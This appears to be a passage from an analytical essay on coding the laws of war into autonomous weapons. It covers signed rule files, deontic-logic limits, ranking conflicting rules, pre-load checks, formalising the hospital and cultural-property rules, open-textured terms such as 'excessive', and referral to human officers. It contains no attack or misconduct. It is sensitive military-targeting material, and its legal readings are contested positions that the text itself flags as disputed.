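The formula is short because most of the detail is in the definitions of its atoms. Someone has to decide whether the 300 metres is measured from the centre of the site or its edge, and whether a parked ambulance counts as a medical site. Everyone who writes rules for the weapon needs to use the same definitions, or one word will have two meanings in the same engine. The stored record might look like this.

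| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Name and version | Rule D, version 2 |
| Source | The number and paragraph of the order, with its original wording |
| Vocabulary | The dictionary that defines "medical site" and how to measure distance |
| Logical form | The formula above |
| Scope | Zone 5, all weapons under the brigade's command |
| Rank | Which rules D overrides, and which override it |
| In force | From 10 March 2026 until withdrawn |
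| Issuing authority | The brigade commander |
| Signature | A code computed from all the other fields with the commander's secret key |

The weapon checks the signature with a matching public key. If anyone has changed 300 to 30, the check fails. A valid signature shows who approved the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the formula matches the order.

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that a legal record must show both when the rule applied to the act and which version was in force when the software evaluated it. Suppose version 1 of rule D mistakenly had a limit of 200 metres, and on 12 March the brigade corrects it to 300 with effect from 10 March. A strike on 11 March, 250 metres from a clinic, breaches the corrected rule, although the weapon followed the version it had. With both details recorded, investigators can see that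 the mistake was in the rule file, not in the software that evaluated it. Arkin's seven-field record has no place for dates or versions.

Allies who use different engines could exchange rules in LegalRuleML, a format that *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes as independent of any one logic. Each ally would still have to translate the rules into its own engine's language, and some languages can't express everything a rule contains.

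### What each language can express

| Language | What it expresses well | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | Fixed true-or-false statements joined by AND, OR and NOT | Rules about "every building"; any difference between what is true and what ought to be |
| Temporal logic | Order in time: always, eventually, until | Any difference between what will happen and what ought to happen |
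| Standard deontic logic | Obligation, permission and prohibition | Time; ranked exceptions; a good treatment of broken duties |
| Defeasible deontic logic | Exceptions, priorities, and duties that replace broken ones | A way to choose the priorities, which people must supply |
| Answer set programming | Defaults and exceptions that a computer can run directly | Built-in obligations, which the programmer has to define |
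| Description logics | Categories and relations, such as "every field hospital is a medical site" | Exceptions and timing |

Temporal logic looks attractive because engineers already use it to verify machines. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, explain why it isn't enough. It is a logic of necessity, in which whatever is necessary is also true:

$$\Box p \to p$$

If $\Box$ means "ought", $\Box p \to p$ means that a weapon that ought to hold fire does hold fire. A breach is then impossible by definition, so no rule can describe what to do after one. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas instead use a deontic logic with a temporal logic inside it to work out how duties change over time. For example, someone who ought to visit a sick relative today or tomorrow, and doesn't go today, ought to go tomorrow. However, their logic derives obligations from the values that people assign to outcomes,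 so it isn't neutral between ethical theories.

Standard deontic logic allows for breaches. In this logic, $\Box p$ means that $p$ is true in every ideal world. There is always at least one ideal world, though the actual world need not be ideal. But the logic has trouble with duties that arise only after a breach. Let $h$ mean that the weapon hits a clinic and $m$ that it alerts the medics.

1. The weapon ought not to hit the clinic: $\Box \neg h$
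2. It hits the clinic: $h$
3. If it hits the clinic, it ought to alert the medics: $h \to \Box m$
4. It ought to be that if it doesn't hit the clinic, it doesn't send a false alarm: $\Box(\neg h \to \neg m)$

The second and third statements give $\Box m$, so the weapon ought to alert the medics, but the first and fourth give $\Box \neg m$, so it ought not to. No ideal world can satisfy both, so the four statements contradict each other. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including a duty to fire again.

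Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, ran a version of the same puzzle about theft and punishment through a theorem prover, which confirmed the contradiction. They also tested two ways of rewriting it. Changing the third statement to $\Box(h \to m)$ removes the contradiction but also leaves the rule without content. The weapon never hits the clinic in an ideal world, so "if it hits the clinic, it does $X$" is true there whatever $X$ is.

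If the fourth statement becomes $\neg h \to \Box \neg m$, the rules are consistent and the duty to alert the medics survives. Furbach and colleagues prefer this version. However, $\Box \neg h$ and $\Box m$ together still describe an odd ideal world, in which medics rush to a clinic that nobody has hit. A duty that follows a breach concerns the best outcome still possible, which standard deontic logic cannot represent separately from the ideal.

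An engine also can't reason backwards from rules written in this preferred form. *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning* (Furbach and Schon, 2014) describes this limitation using a card puzzle from psychology. For a weapon, the rule might be "if you attack the hospital, you ought to have warned it". An engine that knows there was no warning can't conclude that the weapon ought not to attack unless someone adds that as a second rule.

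Defeasible deontic logic handles broken duties with a chain:

$$\Rightarrow_O\ \neg h \otimes m$$

A weapon can be given a duty not to hit a clinic and a second duty to alert the medics if it does. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar pair of rules to a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube around a grid of nine squares. The arm must keep the cube out of the centre square and move it out if it gets in. The rules ran in answer set programming, and each decision took 16.6 milliseconds.

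Answer set programming treats a statement as false if nothing establishes it. This is convenient for "the hospital has received a warning", since no record of a warning should count as no warning, but it is dangerous for "this building is a hospital", because a hospital missing from the data would be treated as not being one. The cemetery missing from the governor's map is an example of the same problem.

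Richer logics can also represent people's beliefs and intentions, but reasoning with them takes longer. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) describes a simulation of software that guards a gun. On a laptop, the software took less than a second to prove that an attacker's gun must lock, and three seconds to prove that a gun must stay unlocked when police need to shoot the attacker. Three seconds would be too slow for a missile interceptor. Treating "ought" as an ordinary property in a simpler logic is faster, but Govindarajulu and colleagues warn that this can quickly produce contradictions.

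### Four rules about one building

Suppose the enemy has set up a command post in a hospital in Zone 5, and four rules apply.

| Rule | Issuer and date | Content |
|---|---|---|
| A | Theatre headquarters, 1 March 2026 | Attacks on enemy command posts in Zone 5 are permitted |
| B | Fourth Geneva Convention, 1949 | Attacks on hospitals are forbidden |
| C | Fourth Geneva Convention, 1949 | An attack on a hospital is permitted if the enemy is misusing it and has ignored a warning |
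| D | Brigade commander, 10 March 2026 | Attacks within 300 metres of a medical site in Zone 5 are forbidden |

Lawyers traditionally settle such conflicts in favour of the higher authority, the more specific rule or the later rule. One rule is more specific than another if it has all the other's conditions and at least one more. The table shows what happens if the engine uses only one of these methods and returns no verdict when the method can't settle a conflict.

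| Situation | By authority | By specificity | By date | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning yet; D not issued | Forbidden | No verdict | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Warning ignored; D not issued | No verdict | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Warning ignored; D in force | No verdict | No verdict | Forbidden | Forbidden |

In the first situation, each of the three methods gives a different result. Ranking by date is the worst, because it lets a headquarters order from 2026 override a treaty from 1949. But ranking by authority can't determine whether a prohibition or its exception prevails, since both come from the same treaty.

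A designer might rank rules by authority first and use specificity to break ties. This gives the intended result in the first two situations but not in the third, where it lets headquarters' permission override the brigade commander's stricter order.

All three results are correct if D is the strongest rule, followed by C, B and A. This ranks a brigade commander's rule above the Geneva Convention, which is acceptable only because D forbids an attack. If D permitted one, it would have to rank below B. A rule's rank therefore depends on what it permits or forbids as well as who issued it.

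Another fault in rule C is that it still permits the attack if headquarters withdraws A, although no commander has then authorised it. A coder can fix this by writing C as a defeater, a kind of rule in defeasible logic that blocks another rule without supporting the opposite conclusion. C then only lifts the ban in B, and permission has to come from an order.

Two weapons with the same four rules and different rankings would treat this hospital differently. The ranking is therefore part of the specification, and commanders should review and sign it along with the rules. Designers don't all agree on the ranking. Bringsjord and colleagues treat legal duties as the weakest kind of moral duty, partly because they want their software to behave ethically where local laws are bad. But a state that loads IHL into a weapon would want the law to prevail over its officers' ethics.

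### Checks before the weapon accepts the rules

Defeasible logic never concludes that an attack is both permitted and forbidden, so a conflict between rules can go unnoticed. If two rules disagree and nobody has ranked them, the engine returns no verdict, and people may not find out until the weapon detects a hospital. The loading software should therefore search for pairs of rules that can apply together, disagree and have no ranking. A set of 200 rules has 19,900 pairs, which a computer can check quickly. The software should also reject circular rankings, in which rule A overrides B, B overrides C and C overrides A.

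Another check is for rules that can never take effect, which are either unnecessary or a sign that someone made a mistake. A rule might require a target to be in two zones that don't overlap, or a stronger rule might always override it. For example, "ask the commander before attacking within 300 metres of a clinic" does nothing if a stronger rule forbids every attack within 500 metres.

The software should also reject any term that the vocabulary doesn't define, which would catch a misspelling like the one in the program by Berreby and colleagues.

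Furbach and colleagues use a theorem prover to test whether a rule adds anything to a set. They replace the rule with its opposite, and if the set becomes contradictory, the rule already followed from the others. This check detects the empty rule about alerting the medics.

They also test whether a rule set guarantees a result. In their example, one hospital robot can end a patient's life support and another can delay pain relief. A rule set that forbids only the delay doesn't guarantee the best outcome, while one that forbids both actions does. The same method could search for any combination of facts under which a weapon's rules would permit an attack on a hospital that has received no warning. This is probably the most valuable check, because a lawyer can state the question without reading the code.

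If a new rule set fails, going back to the old one may be unsafe because the new set might contain a ceasefire. A cautious design could have the weapon enforce the prohibitions from both sets and suspend all permissions until someone repairs the file.

Even a valid rule can cause trouble if it is added during a mission. Waldner and colleagues ran 400 simulations in which they added a rule partway through and withdrew any permission to enter the centre square. The cube was in that square in 152 of them. In 112 of these it had been there with permission, so the change itself put the robot in breach. The duty to move the cube out had been met by the next step in 114 of the 152 cases. An update to a weapon's rules should similarly include instructions for a weapon that is already doing something the new rules forbid.

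### When an order conflicts with IHL

Nearly every permission overlaps with some prohibition in IHL. For example, Rule A permits attacks on command posts, and some command posts are in hospitals. The weapon can accept an order like Rule A because the stronger prohibition will block each unlawful attack.

An order that *requires* attacks needs more care. The order "Attack every vehicle that enters Zone 5" includes ambulances. The engine could accept the order and spare the ambulances, but the commander may be relying on the weapon to stop every vehicle, or may not have thought of ambulances. The loading software should show the commander an example of the conflict and prompt them to revise the order.

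If the weapon could carry out an order only by breaking the law, as with an order to attack a working hospital, it should refuse and report the refusal to the commander and a legal adviser. If the commander objects that the coders have misstated the law, lawyers should correct the stored law and issue a new signed version, under the same two-person control as any other change. This is slower than letting the commander override the refusal, but it fixes the error for every weapon that uses the file.

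Some conflicts will get through all the checks, so the rule set also needs a rule for what to do when other rules conflict. Waldner and colleagues included one in their simulation. When a sign turns red, one rule requires the cube to be in the centre square, another forbids it, and a third requires the robot to stop moving. The version of the robot that puts its obligations first obeyed the third rule at all 1,311 steps where it applied. An aircraft would need a different rule, such as to hold fire and leave the area.

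### What people found when they coded real rules

Attempts to write laws as computer code are much older than autonomous weapons. Blycha and colleagues report that researchers expressed the British Nationality Act as a logic program in 1986, and that the French public finance administration has since coded parts of its tax law. Most current projects are pilots that concentrate on precise rules, such as who qualifies for a benefit. A person still has to decide how to apply provisions that require judgement.

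Formalising rules can also reveal faults in them. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas formalised part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that Intel proposed for self-driving cars. They showed that the rules as written let a car facilitate an accident, so even a car that implemented them perfectly could do so.

Rules can be ambiguous even without vague words like "reasonable". Waldner and colleagues scored the same 400 recorded runs under several readings of the rule that the cube must stay out of the centre square. If the rule applies only to the cube's centre, and only where the cube comes to rest, the robot that puts its obligations first complied in 97.8% of runs. If it applies to any part of the cube, anywhere along its path, the figure falls to 65.5%.

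The order about medical sites is ambiguous in the same way. For a hospital 80 metres wide, measuring from the centre instead of the edge moves the limit by 40 metres. Waldner and colleagues recommend supplying each rule with the measurement its drafters intended, so that the engineer doesn't have to guess.

The gap of 32.3 percentage points shows how much the choice of reading can matter. But one team produced all the readings, so the gap doesn't show how often separate coders would choose different ones. An army could measure this with fairly little effort by giving the same orders to two teams and comparing their verdicts on a few hundred test cases.

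### Signed orders and the Autonomy Under Law Architecture

In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues proposed the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a system for AI agents in general that covers much of this process. A registry links each AI system to a person or organisation legally responsible for it. People then attach signed documents called smart legal instruments to the AI system. These pair ordinary legal text with code where a rule is precise enough. Before the AI system performs an act that these documents cover, a component called the legal interlock checks the act against them. It allows the act, denies it, forwards it or refers it to a responsible person, and records the verdict, the time and the version of the clause.

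The legal text remains authoritative, and the code only has to specify the conduct that the interlock should require or prevent. If nobody has coded a provision, other software checks the act against the wording, or a person decides. This approach doesn't assume that code can capture a whole law, but it leaves the most difficult provisions to the checks that are hardest to inspect.

For armed forces, the rules of engagement and the mission plan become signed documents. Blycha and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. A planner writes the mission in the usual format and pairs paragraphs of it with coded rules. The officer who approves the plan signs it, and the system records that officer as the person who set its limits. Four of the rules run on a dedicated chip in the drone. The chip tests each manoeuvre and blocks any that breaks them, with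 or without a radio link. When contact returns, the drone sends its records to the base, where two more rules run on them.

Headquarters can revoke the mission at any time, but a revocation has no effect until it reaches the drone. The plan therefore also sets limits at which the drone's authority ends even if no message arrives. If one limit is two hours after launch and headquarters revokes the mission after 15 minutes, a drone that is out of contact could carry on for another hour and three-quarters. A shorter limit reduces this risk but ends more rescues early.

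Blycha and colleagues plan to use simulations to measure how much harm their layered safeguards prevent, and they don't claim that the safeguards would eliminate unlawful acts. Three checks that each miss one unlawful act in ten would together miss one in a thousand if their errors were independent, but they may still miss one in ten if all three rely on the same badly written clause.

They leave lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper, although their proposals for armed forces already include blocking attacks that fall outside the rules of engagement and requiring several officers to approve certain kinds of attack. The rescue example is easier because a refused manoeuvre usually only causes a delay, and the drone never has to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage.

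## What a complete and unambiguous rule set would have to contain

Even if an engine loads, signs and ranks its rules correctly, it may have no rule for the situation it faces, or a rule that nobody knows how to apply. A commander would therefore want a rule set that covers every situation in terms that need no interpretation. Covering every situation is easy, but removing the need for interpretation is much harder because the law of war depends on words such as "excessive" and "feasible".

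### Why completeness is easy

Let $S$ be the set of situations that the engine can tell apart, and let $V(s)$ be the set of verdicts its rules give on an attack in situation $s$. The rule set is complete if every situation gets a verdict:

$$\forall s \in S:\ V(s) \neq \emptyset$$

It is consistent if no situation gets contradictory verdicts:

$$\forall s \in S:\ \neg\big(\text{forbidden} \in V(s) \,\land\, \text{permitted} \in V(s)\big)$$

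Here "permitted" includes attacks that a rule requires.

The number of situations doubles with each yes-or-no condition added. Twenty conditions, such as "the target is in the permitted area", give $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ situations. A lawyer who decided one a minute, working eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need almost nine years to decide them all. If each condition can also be "unknown", there are about 3.5 billion situations.

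Nobody has to decide the million situations one by one, since a rule with three conditions settles 131,072 of them at once. A designer can cover the remaining situations with a single default rule, "otherwise hold fire". Any set with this default is complete, even if it contains no other rules, because it gives a verdict in every situation. Those verdicts may still be wrong, since "otherwise attack" would make the set just as complete.

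The default also doesn't correct permissions that are too broad. Suppose a rule permits attacks on the enemy army's vehicles and nobody writes an exception for its ambulances. The rule already permits an attack on an ambulance, so the default never applies. If the vocabulary has no term for medical vehicles, the engine can't distinguish an ambulance from a lorry, and no check for completeness can find the mistake.

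IHL has its own provision for cases that no treaty covers, the Martens Clause, which keeps people under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Boulanin and colleagues report that states and experts disagree about whether the clause is binding law or only moral guidance. On one minimal reading, an act is not lawful merely because no rule forbids it. That reading rules out "otherwise permitted" as a default and fits well with "otherwise hold fire". But nobody has a way to turn public conscience into a condition that software can test.

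### An inventory of the rules

The law of armed conflict comes mostly from more than thirty treaties and from custom, according to the ICRC's *Handbook on International Rules Governing Military Operations*. The ICRC's database lists 161 customary rules, according to the heritage foundation ALIPH. A weapon that only attacks needs a fraction of these rules, since many concern prisoners or occupied territory. But Boulanin and colleagues point out that a weapon used to guard detainees or control crowds would need some of those too.

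The right file also depends on which state uses the weapon. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified Additional Protocol I, according to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan had signed but not ratified it, and Israel and India had not signed. The treaties on cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines likewise bind only the states that have joined them.

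ROE and mission orders apply in addition to the law. Arkin, Wagner and colleagues state in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a weapon must follow both the law and its ROE to be legal. They also describe the law as containing prohibitions, permissions and obligations, whereas Arkin's original governor stored IHL only as prohibitions. The wider description is more accurate, as the following list shows.

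| Part of the rule set | What it has to cover | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| People | Civilians, unless they take a direct part in hostilities; medical staff; fighters who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight | Geneva Conventions; Additional Protocol I, Articles 41 and 51; custom |
| Objects | Homes and other civilian objects; hospitals and ambulances; cultural property; food and water supplies; dams and nuclear power stations; the natural environment | Additional Protocol I, Articles 12 and 52–56; 1954 Hague Convention; custom |
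| Loss and recovery of protection | What ends each kind of protection, which steps must come first, and what restores it | The same treaties |
| Precautions | Verifying the target; choosing the weapon, timing and target; warning civilians | Additional Protocol I, Article 57; custom |
| Cancellation | Stopping if the target is not military, has special protection, or would cost excessive civilian harm | Additional Protocol I, Article 57; custom |
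| Doubt | How to treat people and objects whose status is uncertain | Additional Protocol I, Articles 50 and 52 |
| Weapons | Bans and limits on particular weapons | Treaties that the state has joined; custom |
| After an attack | Searching for and caring for the wounded; recording results; reporting suspected breaches | Geneva Conventions; Additional Protocol I, Article 87 |
| Orders | Permitted area, hours, types of target and approvals | ROE and the mission order |

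Several of these rules depend on facts that change within seconds. Under Article 41, a person $q$ is out of the fight at time $t$ if

$$\big(\text{Captured}(q,t) \lor \text{Surrendering}(q,t) \lor \text{Incapacitated}(q,t)\big) \land \neg\text{Hostile}(q,t) \land \neg\text{Escaping}(q,t)$$

A soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands is protected from that moment, and loses that protection if he picks the rifle up and fires. The ICRC's legal casebook likewise excludes people who continue to fight from its definition of the shipwrecked. The rule set therefore has to specify how often the engine rechecks each fact, and what the weapon does if it has already launched a missile when the target surrenders.

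Holding fire also doesn't fulfil a duty to act. Someone has to look for survivors after an attack, and although an armed drone can't carry them, it can report where they are. According to *Addressing the crisis of medical care in armed conflict* (Gillard, 2026), armed forces must both "respect" and "protect" hospitals. Respecting a hospital mostly means not attacking or misusing it, but protecting it also requires action, such as keeping a road to it open where possible. A rule set that only blocks attacks would leave the duty to protect to people.

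### The hospital rule in full

*Article 19* of the Fourth Geneva Convention (ICRC, 1949) sets out the exception to the protection of civilian hospitals. It is two paragraphs long, but three simple conditions can't capture it. A fuller version has to distinguish the parts of the building, the times, and the particular conduct that the warning was about.

Let $x$ be a hospital, $p$ a part of it, $c$ some conduct there (such as storing rockets), $w$ a warning and $t$ the time. The part loses its special protection under this condition:

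$$\text{Lost}(p,t) \Leftrightarrow \exists c\,\exists w:\ \text{Harmful}(c,p,t) \land \text{ValidWarning}(w,c) \land t > \text{deadline}(w)$$

So harmful conduct must still be going on in that part of the hospital after the deadline in a valid warning about it. (If no time limit is appropriate, the deadline is the moment when the warning arrives.) Two of these terms need definitions of their own:

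$$\text{Harmful}(c,p,t) \Leftrightarrow \text{In}(c,p,t) \land \text{HarmsEnemy}(c) \land \neg\text{Humanitarian}(c) \land \neg\text{Excluded}(c)$$

$$\text{ValidWarning}(w,c) \Leftrightarrow \text{Received}(w) \land \text{Identifies}(w,c) \land \text{ReasonableTime}(w,c)$$

"Excluded" covers acts that the treaties declare harmless. Article 19 lists two of them, nursing wounded fighters and keeping small arms taken from them until someone hands these over. Gillard notes that Additional Protocol I adds guards, and light weapons that staff carry to defend themselves or their patients. The prohibition is then

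$$\text{Hospital}(x) \land \text{PartOf}(p,x) \land \neg\big(\text{Lost}(p,t) \land \text{Objective}(p,t)\big) \Rightarrow \text{Forbidden}(\text{attack } p \text{ at } t)$$

The "Objective" condition is there because losing special protection doesn't make a hospital a lawful target. The hospital must also meet the ordinary definition of a military objective, by contributing effectively to military action and offering a definite military advantage if attacked. Gillard gives the example of fighters who run a cable from a hospital to power their tunnels. This is harmful to the enemy, but it probably doesn't turn any part of the hospital into a military objective.

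The terms differ a lot in how much a machine could do with them.

| Term | Kind | How someone could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| PartOf | Measurable | Compare coordinates with the hospital's perimeter |
| Deadline has passed | Measurable | Read a clock |
| Received | Measurable | Check for a confirmed reply |
| Hospital | Definable by order | Use a list of places that nobody may strike |
| Excluded | Definable by order | Treat all small arms as harmless, which is stricter than the law |
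| Identifies | Definable by order | Require each warning to name the conduct, place and time |
| ReasonableTime | Definable by order, within limits | Set 24 hours for stored weapons, for example, and less for gunfire |
| In | Requires judgement | Interpret signs of activity that sensors can't see directly |
| HarmsEnemy | Requires judgement | Decide whether the conduct helps or hinders military operations |
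| Humanitarian | Requires judgement | Decide whether the conduct belongs to the hospital's medical work |
| Objective | Requires judgement | Assess the contribution to the fighting and the advantage of an attack |

The four terms that require judgement all concern what is happening inside the building and what it means. *Reaffirming IHL's specific protection of hospitals* (Rao and Breitegger, 2025) notes that no treaty defines an act harmful to the enemy, which makes accusations easy to invent and hard to refute. The enemy can also make an honest mistake. Gillard describes how a hospital that admits many wounded fighters may suddenly contain a cluster of mobile phones that the enemy has been tracking. This can look like a communications unit to the enemy.

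Suppose fighters store rockets in the basement of a hospital's west wing. At noon on Monday, the attacker sends a valid warning with a 24-hour limit.

- At 10:00 on Tuesday, the rockets are still there, but the deadline hasn't passed. The formula forbids an attack.
- At 13:00, the rockets are still there. The west wing loses its special protection, and if it is also a military objective, the formula no longer forbids an attack on it. The rest of the hospital keeps its protection. Proportionality will probably still block most attacks, since Gillard expects that only a very limited operation against a hospital could ever be lawful.
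- At 15:00, the fighters remove the rockets, and the formula restores the west wing's protection at once.

The result at 15:00 depends on a disputed reading of the law. The treaties don't specify how a hospital regains protection. Gillard thinks the loss of protection arguably lasts only as long as the harmful conduct, but that repeated misuse could count as one continuing act. Rao and Breitegger report a stronger view, that repeated misuse eventually justifies a permanent loss, though they don't think anyone should rule out recovery. A coder has to choose one of these readings and perhaps a threshold that appears in no treaty, such as three incidents in a month.

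Lawyers also disagree about warnings. According to Gillard, some military manuals exempt troops from the duty to warn when they return fire coming from a hospital. Rao and Breitegger maintain that military necessity never removes that duty. Two states could therefore load different hospital rules into their weapons, and although both sets would be complete and consistent, lawyers could defend either one.

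Interpretations also change while the text stays the same. *Protecting civilians in good faith* (Henckaerts, 2025) introduces a new ICRC commentary on the 1949 Convention that takes account of seven decades of practice. A rule set would need regular revision to keep up with new interpretations, even if states never amended the treaty. New interpretations aren't always improvements, and the ICRC has warned of "corrosive tendencies" in how people interpret and apply the law. A rule set that took the most permissive reading of every term would still be complete.

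Even so, a rule with four terms that require judgement can be useful, because the other conditions are often enough to decide the case. Gillard found it extremely difficult to identify any warnings in recent wars, and knows of no report of one before the attacks on medical facilities in Ukraine, Sudan, Yemen and Myanmar. If there were no warnings, an engine with this formula and the right list of hospitals would have blocked attacks on those hospitals, whatever was happening inside them.

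### The governor's rule for cultural property

Arkin's team published a much shorter formula for cultural property. The team's description of the rule forbids attacks on such property, while the formula forbids engaging any identified target near a cultural landmark. The two lead to different verdicts in common situations.

| Proposed attack | Under IHL | Under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| On a museum that has no military use | Forbidden | Forbidden |
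| On a tank near the museum, with a weapon that won't damage the building | Permitted, if it passes the other tests | Forbidden |
| On the museum while the enemy is firing from it | Sometimes permitted | Forbidden |

The law protects the building from attack and, as far as possible, from damage, but it doesn't forbid all attacks on the land around it. ALIPH summarises the customary rule as a duty to take special care to avoid damaging buildings dedicated to religion, art or science, unless they are military objectives. The 1954 Hague Convention gives cultural property stronger protection, but according to an ICRC factsheet, imperative military necessity can still override its ban on hostile acts. A later protocol, according to the heritage organisation RASHID International, requires attackers to verify that a target isn't protected, minimise damage, and cancel an attack that would do excessive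 damage. The governor's formula contains none of these exceptions or duties, although other parts of the governor deal with collateral damage.

Distance is also a poor proxy for damage. In the prototype's invented data, a gun can damage buildings within half a foot of the point of impact, and a large bomb within 500 feet. Any fixed definition of "near" will be too strict for the gun or too lax for the bomb.

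The governor's refusal to attack the funeral depends on this broad formula. The target is the fighters rather than the graves, and the stored description mentions buildings and monuments but omits cemeteries. IHL might well have allowed the attack if the expected harm to civilian mourners wasn't excessive. Holding fire may still have been the better decision, but the recorded reason is the "laws of war".

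The team's rule for hospitals has a similar omission. It repeats the Convention's statement that hospitals may "in no circumstances" be attacked, but not the exception in the next article.

All these mistakes make the weapon more cautious, so a state could reasonably adopt the same rules as ROE. But it should label them as ROE rather than law, because a commander can withdraw an order the same day, whereas the governor requires two people to change a rule of law. A commander who wrongly reads that the law forbade an attack may also draw the wrong lesson for the next one. The method also doesn't ensure that mistakes are cautious, since a coder who misreads a text can just as easily write a formula narrower than the law.

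### Four terms that the wording leaves open

Lawyers say a word has open texture if its meaning doesn't settle how it applies to new cases. A commander can remove some of this uncertainty by ordering a fixed value for the word, as long as that value is at least as strict as the law in every case the weapon may encounter. Whether such a value exists depends on the word.

A complete rule set would have to define "excessive" civilian harm. In its 2003 judgment on the siege of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive civilian casualties. That test settles whose viewpoint counts, but not how many casualties are too many. The statute of the International Criminal Court uses a different test for criminal liability, asking whether the harm was "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall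 advantage. When they ratified Additional Protocol I, Britain and several other states also declared that they would measure the advantage of an attack as a whole, not of its separate parts. The advantage weighed against the harm from a bomb can therefore depend on whether the bomb is judged alone or as part of a larger attack.

Armed forces sometimes set thresholds for expected civilian deaths in advance. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American air commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. This threshold was used to decide who had to approve a strike, not whether it was lawful. A strike likely to kill five civilians to destroy one lorry is far below 30 and could easily be excessive. Only a limit of zero expected civilian harm removes the need to judge whether the harm is excessive, because there is then no harm to weigh.

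In a declaration that Gillard cites, Britain defines **feasible** as "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. People disagree about how much danger soldiers must accept to spare civilians. An uncrewed weapon avoids part of this dispute because it can take a closer look without risking a pilot. A commander could order a minimum, such as five minutes of observation and two independent sources. But the law requires whatever is feasible at the time, so a weapon that has met the minimum may still have to watch for another ten minutes if it can do so safely.

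**Direct participation in hostilities.** The ICRC's casebook counts civilians who directly participate in hostilities among the people whom an attacker may target. They lose protection only for as long as they participate, and the meanings of "direct" and "as long as" are disputed. In guidance from 2009, the ICRC took the view that someone who assembles a bomb in a workshop doesn't directly participate, but someone who plants it does. Israel's Supreme Court took a broader view in 2006, which included people who service fighters' weapons at any distance from the battlefield. It also held that a member of an armed group who commits a chain of attacks doesn't regain protection during short rests between them. Under the ICRC's guidance, a civilian regains protection between separate acts, but a group member whose continuing role is to fight does not.

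A commander could avoid most of this by ordering the weapon to treat civilians as participants only while they are firing at someone. This is stricter than either reading. It would spare the bomb maker, and also a lookout who directs artillery by telephone, whom nearly every army would consider a lawful target. (Someone firing at a burglar isn't taking part in the war either, so the order would also have to specify whom they are firing at.)

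The rules would have to cover doubt about whether a target is protected. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Britain declared that this rule applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information, and that it doesn't override the duty to protect troops. The US Defense Department used to deny in its law of war manual that customary law contained any such presumption. Since 2023, the department has instructed commanders in the manual to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

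A commander can fairly easily set a numerical threshold for doubt, for example by requiring 95% confidence that a person is a fighter. If the system's estimates are accurate, 100 attacks on single people at exactly that level would hit about five civilians. No treaty specifies whether that is acceptable. A single threshold also doesn't account for the time available. A 5% risk is harder to justify when the weapon can safely wait and check again than when it must decide immediately.

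### Restricting the mission until the rules are clear

One reply to all this is that a weapon doesn't need the whole law. It needs only a set of conditions that is enough to make an attack lawful:

$$\text{Permitted}(a) \Rightarrow \text{Lawful}(a)$$

The rules in such a weapon block many lawful attacks, but they never permit an unlawful one if the weapon's information is correct.

Orders can settle many conditions before launch. If they settle 12 of the 20 conditions, only $2^8 = 256$ situations remain, which a lawyer could review in an afternoon at one minute each. Orders can also make difficult terms irrelevant. Kwik and colleagues note that a system can skip the tests for proportionality and harm minimisation if it will operate only where there are no civilians. A ban on attacking anything inside a hospital's perimeter would replace the formula above with one measurable condition and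 a list of hospitals.

An uncrewed boat that attacks only warships, for six hours in a closed area of open sea, would need very few rules about civilians. It would still need some other rules, such as those for sailors in the water after the first hit, who are protected as long as they don't continue fighting. The boat's owners also have to take all possible measures to search for them.

The main drawback of settling conditions by order is that each one becomes an assumption that may turn out to be false. If a fishing boat drifts into the area, the weapon has to detect it and stop. Assumptions are more likely to fail the longer the mission lasts and the further the weapon travels. Boulanin and colleagues list as open questions how much time IHL allows between activating a weapon and suspending its operation, and whether IHL limits how far the weapon may travel.

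A restricted weapon is also useless in many of the places where a rule-following machine might do the most good. Arkin's moral argument for the governor is based on how soldiers mistreat civilians, and a weapon that works only where there are no civilians can't improve on soldiers' treatment of them. An enemy could also exploit a fixed ban by hiding rockets in hospitals, but this problem is smaller than it sounds because using hospitals as shields is itself unlawful and the other side can still send soldiers to deal with the rockets.

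### Sending unclear cases to a person

The other reply is to let the engine decide clear cases and refer the rest. It needs to refer a case only if the verdict depends on terms that require judgement, which it can check by trying both "true" and "false" for each of them. The hospital formula has four such terms, so there are 16 combinations to try. If nobody has sent a warning, all 16 give "forbidden", and the engine can decide the case without asking anyone. If someone sent a valid warning and the deadline has passed, the verdict depends on these terms, and the engine should refer the case with a list of the questions that need an answer.

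Boulanin and colleagues point out that autonomous weapons can operate where communication is impossible and react faster than other weapons. Referral gives up both advantages. If no answer comes, the safe response is to hold fire, so a weapon that is usually out of contact ends up with a restricted mission anyway.

Referral also needs people. If 40 weapons each refer five cases an hour and each case takes five minutes, the force needs 17 officers who do nothing else. Fewer officers would have to hurry or leave cases unanswered. Approval may also become routine. The New York Times reported in July 2003 that American commanders had proposed more than 50 strikes above the limit of 30 civilian deaths in Iraq, and that the defence secretary had approved all of them. The commanders may have proposed only strikes they could justify, but these figures are no evidence that the extra step prevented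 any strikes.

Having an officer decide what counts as "excessive" doesn't make the word more precise, and two officers may judge the same case differently. But an officer can consider facts that no rule mentions and can later be asked to justify the decision. That fits a legal standard based on what a reasonable commander would do.

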